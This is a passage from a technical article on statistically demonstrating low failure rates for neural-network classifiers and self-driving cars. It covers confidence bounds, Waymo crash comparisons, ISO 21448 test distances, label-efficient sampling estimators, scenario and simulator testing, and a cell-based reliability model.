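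The usual remedy is to have a person re-examine every image on which the classifier and the label disagree. This removes the false alarms and takes little work, because disagreements are rare. It does not catch images where the classifier and the label are wrong in the same way, since nobody looks at those again. Such shared mistakes are plausible because a sign too blurred for the classifier may also mislead a person who sees only the same image. The risk is greater if another neural network supplies the labels.

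If the oracle repeats half of the classifier's errors, the test detects only the other half, and the tester needs twice as many images for the same claim. If shared mistakes occur in one image out of 10,000, the pmi is at least 0.0001 even after a million tests without a recorded failure. More testing cannot reduce this lower bound, but better labels can, for example if the oracle uses a survey of the signs along the road instead of the camera's images.

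### Why testing cannot show extremely low failure rates

The rule of three also applies to continuously operating systems, for which engineers count hours instead of separate tests. Civil aviation allows a failure that would destroy an aircraft at most about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

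Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument about software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer may expect of a system that has run for t hours without failing. Suppose the observer begins with no opinion and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. The clean record makes high rates less plausible, in proportion to e^(−λt), and the chance of a further s hours without failure is

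∫ t · e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the result is one half. Based on its record alone, a system that has worked for ten years without failure has only an even chance of working for ten more. For a 99% chance of ten more years, it would need to have worked for 990 years without failure.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also argued that equipping an aircraft with several programs written by separate teams does not avoid the need for such long testing. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the rates gives a tiny chance that all fail together, but this calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. In experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, and measuring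 how often they do so takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as mathematical proofs, careful development and experience with similar products. They accepted that all of it can justify more confidence but found no way to turn it into a figure as low as one in a billion. Both papers argue that nobody can demonstrate such reliability before the system goes into service, not that software can't achieve it. A large fleet may accumulate the necessary hours afterwards, but the public bears the risk in the meantime.

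Testing can still show that a classifier meets a more modest target, such as a failure rate below 0.001 or even 0.0001 per input, if the test data is labelled accurately enough. This is a strong reason to design a vehicle so that no single classifier output can cause an accident.

### 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as one test gives

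n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a death.

Even that would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% takes far longer. The random variation in a count is about its square root, so the estimate needs about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they are safer takes about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

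### Test distances in ISO 21448

The test-distance formula in ISO 21448 is equivalent:

distance = −ln(α) / A

where A is the highest acceptable rate of harm per kilometre or mile. With α at 0.05 and A at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it gives the same 275 million miles.

Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the standard's example of an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions gives the average distance per collision. With invented figures of 700 billion km and 200,000 collisions a year, that is 3.5 million km, so the test must cover about three times that distance, 10.5 million km, without any needless braking.

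That requirement is stricter than it needs to be, because most needless braking harms nobody. The standard therefore allows the manufacturer to divide A by the probability that the braking leads to harm:

acceptable rate of needless braking = A / (P(another car is close behind) × P(its driver cannot avoid a collision) × P(the collision is severe enough to count))

If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the acceptable rate is 20 times higher and the test distance falls to about 525,000 km. This reduction is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation does not account for uncertainty in the probabilities, and that they can depend on the system itself, since an automated car influences which situations it encounters.

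A further variant splits the rate of hazardous behaviour itself into how often a triggering situation occurs and how often the system then fails. A tester can estimate these separately, perhaps from different data. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence, because the two 2.5% chances of error add up to at most 5%. Splitting the rate saves effort when the triggering situation is much more common than the failure.

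Deriving the test distance in the same way for self-driving cars leads to tests that nobody can carry out. For cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, the draft technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests that about as much test driving as for today's driver assistance "seems appropriate". This amount is a practical compromise and does not follow from the formula. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of shortening road tests. They found gaps or other substantial weaknesses in all of them, and found that none could replace road testing completely.

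### What driverless taxis have shown

Driving 275 million miles seemed out of reach in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said the total was above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has compared part of this record with human driving. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. These include scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. About 22% of 736 crashes by several companies' cars from 2021 to 2024 met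 that standard (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 64 of the crashes that met it, in about 50 million miles of driving without a human.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports this as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. Given the random variation in a count of 64, the reduction is somewhere between 60% and 76%. The researchers could also have misjudged which crashes to count, but they would have had to wrongly discard about 139 of Waymo's driverless crashes to erase the difference.

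The rule of three shows why 50 million miles are more than enough for this purpose but too few for others. For each human rate, the table gives the distance an autonomous system would have to drive without an event to show, at 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher. The first human rate is from the IIHS study, the next three are Waymo's estimates for human drivers where it operates, and the last is the national figure that Kalra and Paddock used.

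| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that a person would report to the police | 4.06 | 0.7 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That is about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 7.75 divided by the distance, or 0.029 per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate.

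Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Its cars had covered 67 million miles in Los Angeles, enough for a firm conclusion, but only 8.6 million in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the Atlanta mileage, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of recording none.

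### Is the comparison fair?

The result depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but the method may also explain part of the gap. Waymo weights the human crash rates by the districts where its cars drive most, and busier districts have more crashes. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, though this was based on few miles of driving.

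Both analyses leave out motorways, but half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data still happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes, according to Electrek. Slower streets may therefore explain some of the difference in injuries. Empty cars may explain another part, since Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. This answers the concern about empty cars but not the one about slow streets, because airbags also open less often at low speed.

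Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, has long argued that comparisons of this kind cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe enough. He objects, among other things, that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that the comparison measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent-model cars. Newer cars make the comparison tougher, but it still includes inattentive drivers.

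Koopman also objects that a good average can hide reckless behaviour in particular situations, or a shift of risk onto people outside the car. Waymo's figures give little support to the concern about people outside the car. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The concern about reckless behaviour is harder to dismiss. TechSpot reports that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, a fault that a crash rate for city streets would not reveal. Waymo says that its safety case, not the crash data, is meant to show that its cars are safe enough.

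### Deaths, new versions and single classifiers

Koopman and Waymo agree that the distance is still too short to draw conclusions about deaths. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles at the national rate, so even a record with none would only just have been informative. A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise the required distance from 275 to about 435 million miles. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as one combined figure. That figure is encouragingly low, but it implies a low death rate only if the cars' serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers.

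Koopman objects that the miles were driven by many software versions, and that a new version could contain a new fault. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data would leave too little for each version. This reply justifies using the average to describe past performance, but not to make a claim about the latest release. Even if that release had driven 10 million miles without a serious crash, its record alone would give an upper bound of 0.3 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.21.

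The record contains even less information about any single classifier. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes cameras, lidar and radar that compensate for one another's weaknesses, and a separate safety system that checks every planned path and can block it. A misread sign may therefore never appear in the crash record. At 25 mph, a camera that takes ten images a second would have taken about 390 billion over the 271.3 million miles. Estimating pmi from these images would require a random sample of them and the correct labels, and the crash reports contain neither.

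## Can chosen or simulated tests replace random ones?

Most inputs in a random test are easy for a good classifier, yet someone has to label them all. A tester can get by with fewer labels by picking more of the inputs that are likely to cause errors, then correcting for that choice when estimating the error rate. Simulation can save even more labeling, because a simulator supplies the correct label for each scene. Both approaches save a lot of work when errors are fairly common and partly predictable, but they help much less in showing that errors are extremely rare.

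### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the possible inputs into groups, called strata. The tester estimates the error rate in each stratum and weights it by that stratum's share of actual use:

estimated pmi = Σ Wₕ · (errors in stratum h / tests in stratum h)

where Wₕ is the share of stratum h in the operational profile. Take the invented sign classifier that mislabels 0.1% of its inputs by day and 2% at night, in the fleet that meets 10% of its signs at night. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 day images and 500 night images and finds 1 and 10 errors. The raw error rate is 11 in 1,500, or 0.0073, which is far too high. Weighting the two rates by the fleet's shares of day and night inputs gives the true pmi of 0.0029.

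The weights remove the bias for any mix of tests, but the mix still affects how much the estimate varies by chance. If pₕ is the error rate in a stratum and nₕ the number of tests there, the variance is

Σ Wₕ² · pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when nₕ is proportional to Wₕ · √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. In the example, this product is 0.9 × 0.0316 = 0.0284 for day and 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.014 for night, so about a third of the tests should take place at night, although night provides only a tenth of the inputs.

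The table shows how many labels the tester needs for a standard error of 0.0005, meaning the estimate is typically off by about that much.

| Method | Share of tests at night | Labels needed | Compared with simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 10%, by chance | 11,570 | – |
| Stratified, same mix as in use | 10% | 11,440 | 1% fewer |
| Stratified, best allocation | 33% | 7,210 | 38% fewer |
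| Stratified, equal numbers | 50% | 8,040 | 30% fewer |
| Stratified, nearly all at night | 90% | 33,240 | nearly three times as many |

Fixing the night share at exactly 10% saves almost no tests. The saving comes from running a larger share at night, but too large a share leaves the day rate uncertain, and that rate applies to 90% of the inputs.

The best allocation depends on the error rates, which the tester does not know in advance and has to guess or estimate from a small pilot test. A wrong guess increases the number of labels needed. For example, if the classifier were equally good by day and at night, running a third of the tests at night would take about 25% more labels than simple random sampling to reach the same precision.

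### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual inputs. Suppose the tester has a pool of N unlabelled inputs from actual use and makes n draws, picking input i with probability πᵢ each time. With zᵢ equal to 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, the estimate is

estimated pmi = (1 / nN) · Σ zᵢ / πᵢ

with the sum taken over the inputs drawn. If the tester draws an image three times as often as simple random sampling would, an error on it counts one third as much. The pool must itself represent the operation, because the weights only restore the mix of inputs in the pool.

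The tester also has to know the probabilities. If nobody recorded how the test inputs were chosen, an analyst must estimate the weights by comparing the labelled inputs with the whole pool. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) tried three ways of doing this on audio classifiers. Targeted selection strongly distorted the measured accuracy, and the corrections worked better for some selection methods than for others.

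In theory, the best sampler draws each input with probability proportional to the size of the classifier's error on it. For labels that are simply right or wrong, it would draw only misclassified inputs, but this requires knowing in advance which inputs those are. Practical methods instead rely on signals available before anyone labels the input. One is the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Another is how far the network's internal response to an input lies from its responses to the training data.

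### Estimators built for neural networks

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, tested both kinds of signal. For the first, they sorted the images by confidence and took 20% of the sample from the most confident 80% of images, 40% from the next 10%, and 40% from the least confident 10%. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this reduced the variance to 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling. Since variance is inversely proportional to sample size, the method needed 62% to 80% fewer labels for the same variance.

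They then trained networks on data with the labels of two digits swapped, such as 8 and 0. On these networks, the same method had 2.9 to 3.8 times the variance of random sampling. A network trained this way can be confidently wrong about the swapped digits, so many of its errors fall among the images that the method rarely tests. The method's allocation of tests explains the size of the increase, because if errors are equally common at every level of confidence, the variance rises by a factor of 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25.

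Their other method uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, just before the network computes its answer. The algorithm starts with 30 random images and repeatedly adds five more, picking each batch from 300 random candidates so that the outputs for the sample resemble those for the whole pool. In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and steering angles, the variance was 0.375 to 0.708 times that of random sampling. Li and colleagues concluded that the method needs only about half as many labels as random sampling, even for networks trained on swapped labels. The saving was smallest, about 30%, for the most accurate network, which was right 98.7% of the time.

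Later experiments did not confirm that saving. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) ran the method on five networks with 200 labels each. It was clearly more precise than random sampling on one network, about as precise on another and slightly less precise on the other three.

Their own method, DeepEST, looks for errors and estimates accuracy at the same time. It picks the first image at random. After that, it usually favours images that look risky, for example because the network's confidence is below 0.7, but it picks at random in about one draw in five. It weights each result according to the image's chance of selection. The table shows averages over 30 repetitions with 200 labels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The combined version of DeepEST uses both confidence and distance from the training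 data.

| Images | Network's accuracy | Errors found: random | Errors found: DeepEST, confidence | Errors found: DeepEST, combined | Squared error relative to random: confidence | Squared error relative to random: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.05% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| MNIST | 98.68% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.66% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
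| CIFAR-10 | 93.59% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.48% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Using confidence alone, DeepEST found by far the most errors, which helps developers, but its estimates were less precise than random sampling's on all five networks. The combined version was much more precise than random sampling on three networks and less precise on two. Its gain on handwritten digits is impressive, but a tester with a new classifier could not know in advance whether it would be more or less precise.

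*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods, five of them new, on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. Stratified sampling was the most dependable, ranking among the three most accurate methods in 22 of 24 comparisons. DeepEST never ranked in the top three. Simple random sampling did in half of the comparisons, even though it uses no information about the images.

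### Newer estimators

Most work since then builds on active testing, which Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2021. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how badly the classifier will do on each unlabelled input. The tester uses these predictions to choose which input to label next, then weights the results to correct for the bias this introduces.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to language models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies an approximate version of the allocation rule from the day and night example to these models. For classifiers already in service, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines strata with importance sampling.

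*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) also uses a strong existing model, the proxy, to label the whole pool cheaply. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the proxy on 1.5% of 100,000 images, and people then label a random 1,000 of them. In this sample, the classifier disagrees with the proxy on 1.2% and with the people on 1.6%. The sample seems to contain too few difficult images, since its disagreement with the proxy is 0.3 percentage points lower than the pool's. Adding those 0.3 points to the 1.6% gives an estimate of 1.9% for the whole pool.

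In general, the method replaces the measured loss ℓ on each labelled input with

ℓ − λ · (ℓ′ − R′)

where ℓ′ is the loss according to the proxy, R′ is the average of ℓ′ over the pool, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Over the whole pool the corrections cancel out, so even a poor proxy does not bias the estimate. If ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². In the example, λ is 1. When the proxy's losses vary about as much as the true ones, this reduces the variance only if ρ is above 0.5. A λ of 0.5 needs a correlation above only 0.25.

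Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. On two sets of photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, simple random sampling was more accurate than the older form of active testing, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The new method was more accurate than random sampling in all but one case, in which the two were about equal. Its confidence intervals reached their intended coverage of 90%. These results are for the average loss, which depends on the probability the classifier gives the correct label, rather than for the share of labels it gets wrong. The intervals also rely on a large-sample approximation, which becomes poor when the sample contains few or no errors.

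The root-mean-square error, the usual summary of an estimator's accuracy, can hide a bias when estimates vary little between repetitions. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, used active testing on a text classifier with a true accuracy of 69.5%. With 60 to 100 labels, the average estimate was consistently too high, but the root-mean-square error hardly changed because the estimates varied less from run to run as the bias grew.

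A method that works on images may not work as well on other data. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tried 13 ways of selecting tests on 17 models that classify program code. Only some findings from image classifiers also held for these models. Uncertainty signals, such as low confidence, were good for finding errors early. Signals based on the network's internal responses gave more robust estimates of accuracy, but the results varied considerably between tasks and models.

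### Errors that nothing predicts

All these methods save labels only to the extent that some signal predicts the errors. Suppose a classifier has a pmi of 0.001, with half of its errors in the 1% of images that a signal marks as risky and the other half spread evenly over the rest. The best allocation of labels between the two groups then needs about 40% fewer labels than random sampling. Even if the signal identified the first half of the errors perfectly, the saving could not exceed about 50%, because the tester would still have to find the other half by chance. Halving the number of labels is useful, but it is not enough to make verifying a failure rate of one in a billion practical.

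Confident errors can also make the estimate unstable. Suppose a method draws an image 50 times less often than random sampling would, because the classifier is so sure of its answer. If that answer is wrong, the method has to count the error 50 times. In a test with 200 labels, this image adds 50/200, or 25 percentage points, to the estimated error rate. If the method doesn't draw the image, the estimate is slightly too low. The two cases average out over many repetitions, but a tester usually runs the test only once.

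Guerriero and colleagues saw such spikes in a method that first picks a stratum by its apparent risk and then an image within it. In a few cases, its estimates were better with 50 labels than with 800. Other methods that favoured risky images were more stable.

Choosing risky inputs can weaken the result even when no test fails. About 3,000 random tests without an error give a 95% upper bound of 0.001 on the pmi. Suppose the tester instead runs 1,000 of the 3,000 tests at night and again finds no error. The errors might all occur by day, where there were only 2,000 tests. These tests rule out a daytime error rate above 0.0015, but because 90% of inputs occur by day, a rate just below that would give a pmi of about 0.9 × 0.0015 = 0.00135. The bound is therefore 35% higher than for random tests. To tighten this bound, the tester would have to justify an assumption about where the errors are,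 for example that the classifier is never worse by day than at night.

### Random driving and chosen scenarios

Developers of self-driving cars often prefer scenario-based testing to driving long distances. They define types of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, then vary details such as speed, distance and weather. Most of these tests take place in simulators or on test tracks.

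*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) measures risk as the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from actual driving. This is the same idea as pmi, with a scenario as the demand. If the developers know how often each type of scenario occurs, they can estimate the risk from scenario tests the same way they would from strata. Without those frequencies, they can't estimate the risk even if they test every type on the list.

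Developers also use scenarios to find faults and repair them. To compare the two approaches for this purpose, Zhao and colleagues adapt a 1998 model of software testing. Suppose that a car has a single fault, which causes a failure in a random scenario with probability q. If testing reveals the fault, the developers remove it completely, and otherwise it stays. After t random tests, the expected risk is

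q · (1 − q)ᵗ

because (1 − q)ᵗ is the chance that no test reveals the fault. For scenario-based testing, let tᵢ be the number of tests of type i and dᵢ the chance that one of them reveals the fault. The expected risk is then

q · Π (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

with the product taken over all types. If every type is equally likely to reveal the fault, scenario-based testing is better when that chance is greater than q.

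The comparison is more interesting when the fault affects only one type of scenario. Suppose there are 20 types, the developers run 100 tests of each, and q is 0.0005. If the affected type accounts for 1% of actual driving, a test of that type reveals the fault with probability 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.05. The same calculation for more common types gives these results:

| Share of the affected type in actual driving | Expected risk after 2,000 random tests | Expected risk after 2,000 scenario tests |
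|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000184 | 0.000003 |
| 5% | 0.000184 | 0.000183 |
| 25% | 0.000184 | 0.000409 |

Scenario-based testing is far better for a fault in a rare type of situation, because random driving seldom reaches it. But if the type is common, random driving is better, because the scenario programme runs 95% of its tests on other types. With equal numbers of tests per type, random driving becomes better when the affected type makes up more than one in 20 situations on the road. Zhao and colleagues end their version of this example by writing that scenario-based testing leaves the lower risk when the affected type is common. This is a slip, since their inequality shows that random driving does.

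The model assumes perfect repairs, which is optimistic for a neural network. Retraining may only partly correct an error, and it can change the network's outputs for other inputs.

The number of faults found is also a poor measure of how much safety improves. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults may improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years. Random driving tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures before it finds the others.

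### Searching for rare failures in a simulator

Simulated tests need no human labels, but measuring rare failures still takes many runs. To estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of about ε, plain random simulation needs roughly (1 − p) / (p · ε²) runs. For a probability of one in a million and a relative error of 10%, that is about 100 million runs.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reduced the number of simulations needed by grading how dangerous each simulated drive is, for example by its shortest time to a collision. Their program keeps the more dangerous drives and varies them to produce even more dangerous ones. It estimates the failure rate as a product of larger probabilities, a technique known as multilevel splitting. They applied it to a 2019 version of OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system.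 In simulated motorway traffic, they estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth as many simulations as standard methods.

This is a much larger saving than label-saving methods achieve with real images, but it depends on near misses that lead towards the failures. If a classifier confidently misreads one unusual sign, there may be no near misses to follow. The failure rate also depends on how the simulator models other drivers and how often it produces each situation. A more efficient search estimates the failure rate in the simulator more precisely, but that rate may differ from the rate on the road.

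### Does the simulator match the road?

Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by comparing its failure rate with the one on the road. The simulator passes if the two estimated rates differ by less than a tolerance ε with probability above 1 − α. In their example, ε is 0.02, the required probability is 0.95, and a near miss counts as a failure.

The car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 0.034, and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios, a rate of 0.0225. The simulated rate is 0.0115 lower. Each rate has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n, which gives 0.0000657 for the road and 0.000011 for the simulator. The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the sum of these variances, about 0.0088. If the difference follows a normal distribution centred on −0.0115, the probability that it lies between −0.02 and 0.02 is 0.83, so the simulator fails because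 this is below 0.95.

Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near misses, raises the probability to 0.91. More simulation cannot remove the uncertainty from the 500 road scenarios or any real difference between the simulator and the road. In the example, the developers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios. The difference shrinks to 0.005, and the simulator narrowly passes.

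A standard equivalence test gives the same three verdicts. It uses two one-sided tests to check that the difference is above −ε and below ε. Zhu and colleagues use the same test to judge label-saving estimators, because it tolerates small biases that don't matter in practice.

Passing the check supports only a weak claim. Zhao and colleagues then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and find 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0269 to 0.0298 for the near-miss rate in the simulator. If the rate on the road may differ by up to 0.02, it could be from about 0.007 to 0.050. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower interval, from 0.018 to 0.050.

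Adjusting the simulator until it passes also makes the check less convincing. The developers compare each new version with the same 500 road scenarios, so they may fit the simulator to chance features of that sample. New road data would provide a fairer test.

The check does not work for rare failures. If the true failure rate on the road is 0.0001, there is a 95% chance that 500 road scenarios will contain no failures. If the simulator also produces none, both estimated rates and both estimated variances are zero, and the formula gives perfect agreement. A simulator in which the car fails in 1% of scenarios, a hundred times too often, would also pass, because 0.01 is within the tolerance of 0.02.

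A smaller tolerance requires far more driving. To check agreement to within 0.00005, half the true rate, the developers would need about 150,000 road scenarios even if the simulator were perfect. Those road tests alone would measure the failure rate to that precision.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation doesn't hold when failures are rare, and that a small road sample will usually contain none. They suggest combining the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development, but leave the method for later work. They also point out that a simulator can match the failure rate on the road while producing different failures. It might produce harmless failures that don't occur on the road and miss an equal number of real hazards. The missed hazards are much more dangerous, but the check treats differences in both directions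 alike.

### Reducing the driving required by ISO 21448

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten the road tests derived from ISO 21448. For each method, they looked for the step of the derivation at which it would reduce the amount of driving. They recorded a missing link wherever they could not fit the method into the derivation or calculate its effect.

Besides missing links, their catalogue rates each method on whether its effect can be quantified, what threatens its validity and whether it works on a black box, without access to the system's inner workings. Stratified sampling would do well on the first and last criteria, because the variance formula quantifies its effect and it needs only the system's outputs. The main threat to its validity is an inaccurate operational profile, since wrong weights give a wrong estimate however many tests the manufacturer runs. Simulation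 has a more serious gap, because it needs a proven link between failure rates in the simulator and on the road. This fits the finding of Betschinske and colleagues that no method fully replaces road testing.

They also distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk that a system poses to society. Scenario-based tests measure the first, while the standard's road test is meant to estimate the second. ISO 21448 requires evidence about both known hazardous scenarios and ones nobody has identified yet. Developers cannot write a test scenario for a situation they have not thought of. For these situations, the standard recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods.

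## How can robustness tests and the mix of inputs be combined into one estimate?

A labelled test image normally gives one result, which is whether the classifier gets it right. Slight camera noise does not change what the image shows, so the same label is correct for thousands of slightly altered copies. A computer can generate these copies and run the classifier on them without further human labelling. The share the classifier gets wrong measures its robustness around that image.

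In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a reliability assessment model that weights robustness test results by how often similar inputs occur in use. In a 2023 journal article, Dong and colleagues revised how the model treats images and tried it on robots. The model can assess any type of trained classifier.

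### A weighted sum over cells

The model divides all possible inputs into small regions, called cells, and assumes that all inputs in a cell share one correct label. The integral that defines pmi then splits into one integral per cell:

pmi = Σ ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Inside cell i, the density Op(x) equals the chance Opᵢ that an input falls in the cell at all, multiplied by the density Op(x | cell i) of the inputs within it. Taking Opᵢ out of the integral leaves

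λᵢ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x | cell i) dx = 1 − R(cell i, correct label)

which is the chance that a random input from the cell gets the wrong label. R is the graded robustness that Dong and colleagues define, measured against the ground truth. The whole model therefore rests on one line:

pmi = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Stratified sampling uses the same sum, with strata in place of cells. But a tester who stratifies by day and night needs many labelled images in each stratum, whereas one known label applies to every input in a cell.

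An invented example with four cells shows how the sum works:

| Cell | Chance that an input falls in the cell | Chance of error within the cell | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0118 |

The classifier mislabels about one input in 85. The unweighted average of the four error rates is 0.053, more than four times as high, because it gives cell D as much weight as cell A. D receives only 5% of inputs but causes 85% of the errors. If D's share rose to 10% and A's fell to 45%, pmi would rise to 0.0218, so the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on how well the assessor knows the frequency of a rare, difficult cell.

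### Step 1: choosing the size of the cells

A cell must be small enough to contain only one correct label. In 2020, Yang and colleagues found that in the image collections they studied, images with different correct labels were always at least some distance 2r apart. This property is called r-separation. Dong and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the pixel that differs most, so two images are 0.1 apart if that pixel differs by a tenth of the full brightness range. If every point of a cell lies within r of the centre, no two points in it are more than 2r apart, so the cell should not contain images with different correct labels. Yang and colleagues found that r was three to seven times as large as the alterations that robustness researchers usually test.

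Nobody knows r for all possible images, so the assessor estimates it from the distance between the two closest examples with different labels. More data can only reduce this distance.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the steps on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, the railway division of Siemens. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The task is to train a classifier and state an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next random point. Zhao and colleagues estimated r at 0.004013 and chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

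### Step 2: estimating how often each cell occurs

The usual way to turn a set of data points into a smooth profile is kernel density estimation. It places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. For inputs that consist of a single number, the formula is

Op(x) ≈ (1 / nh) · Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

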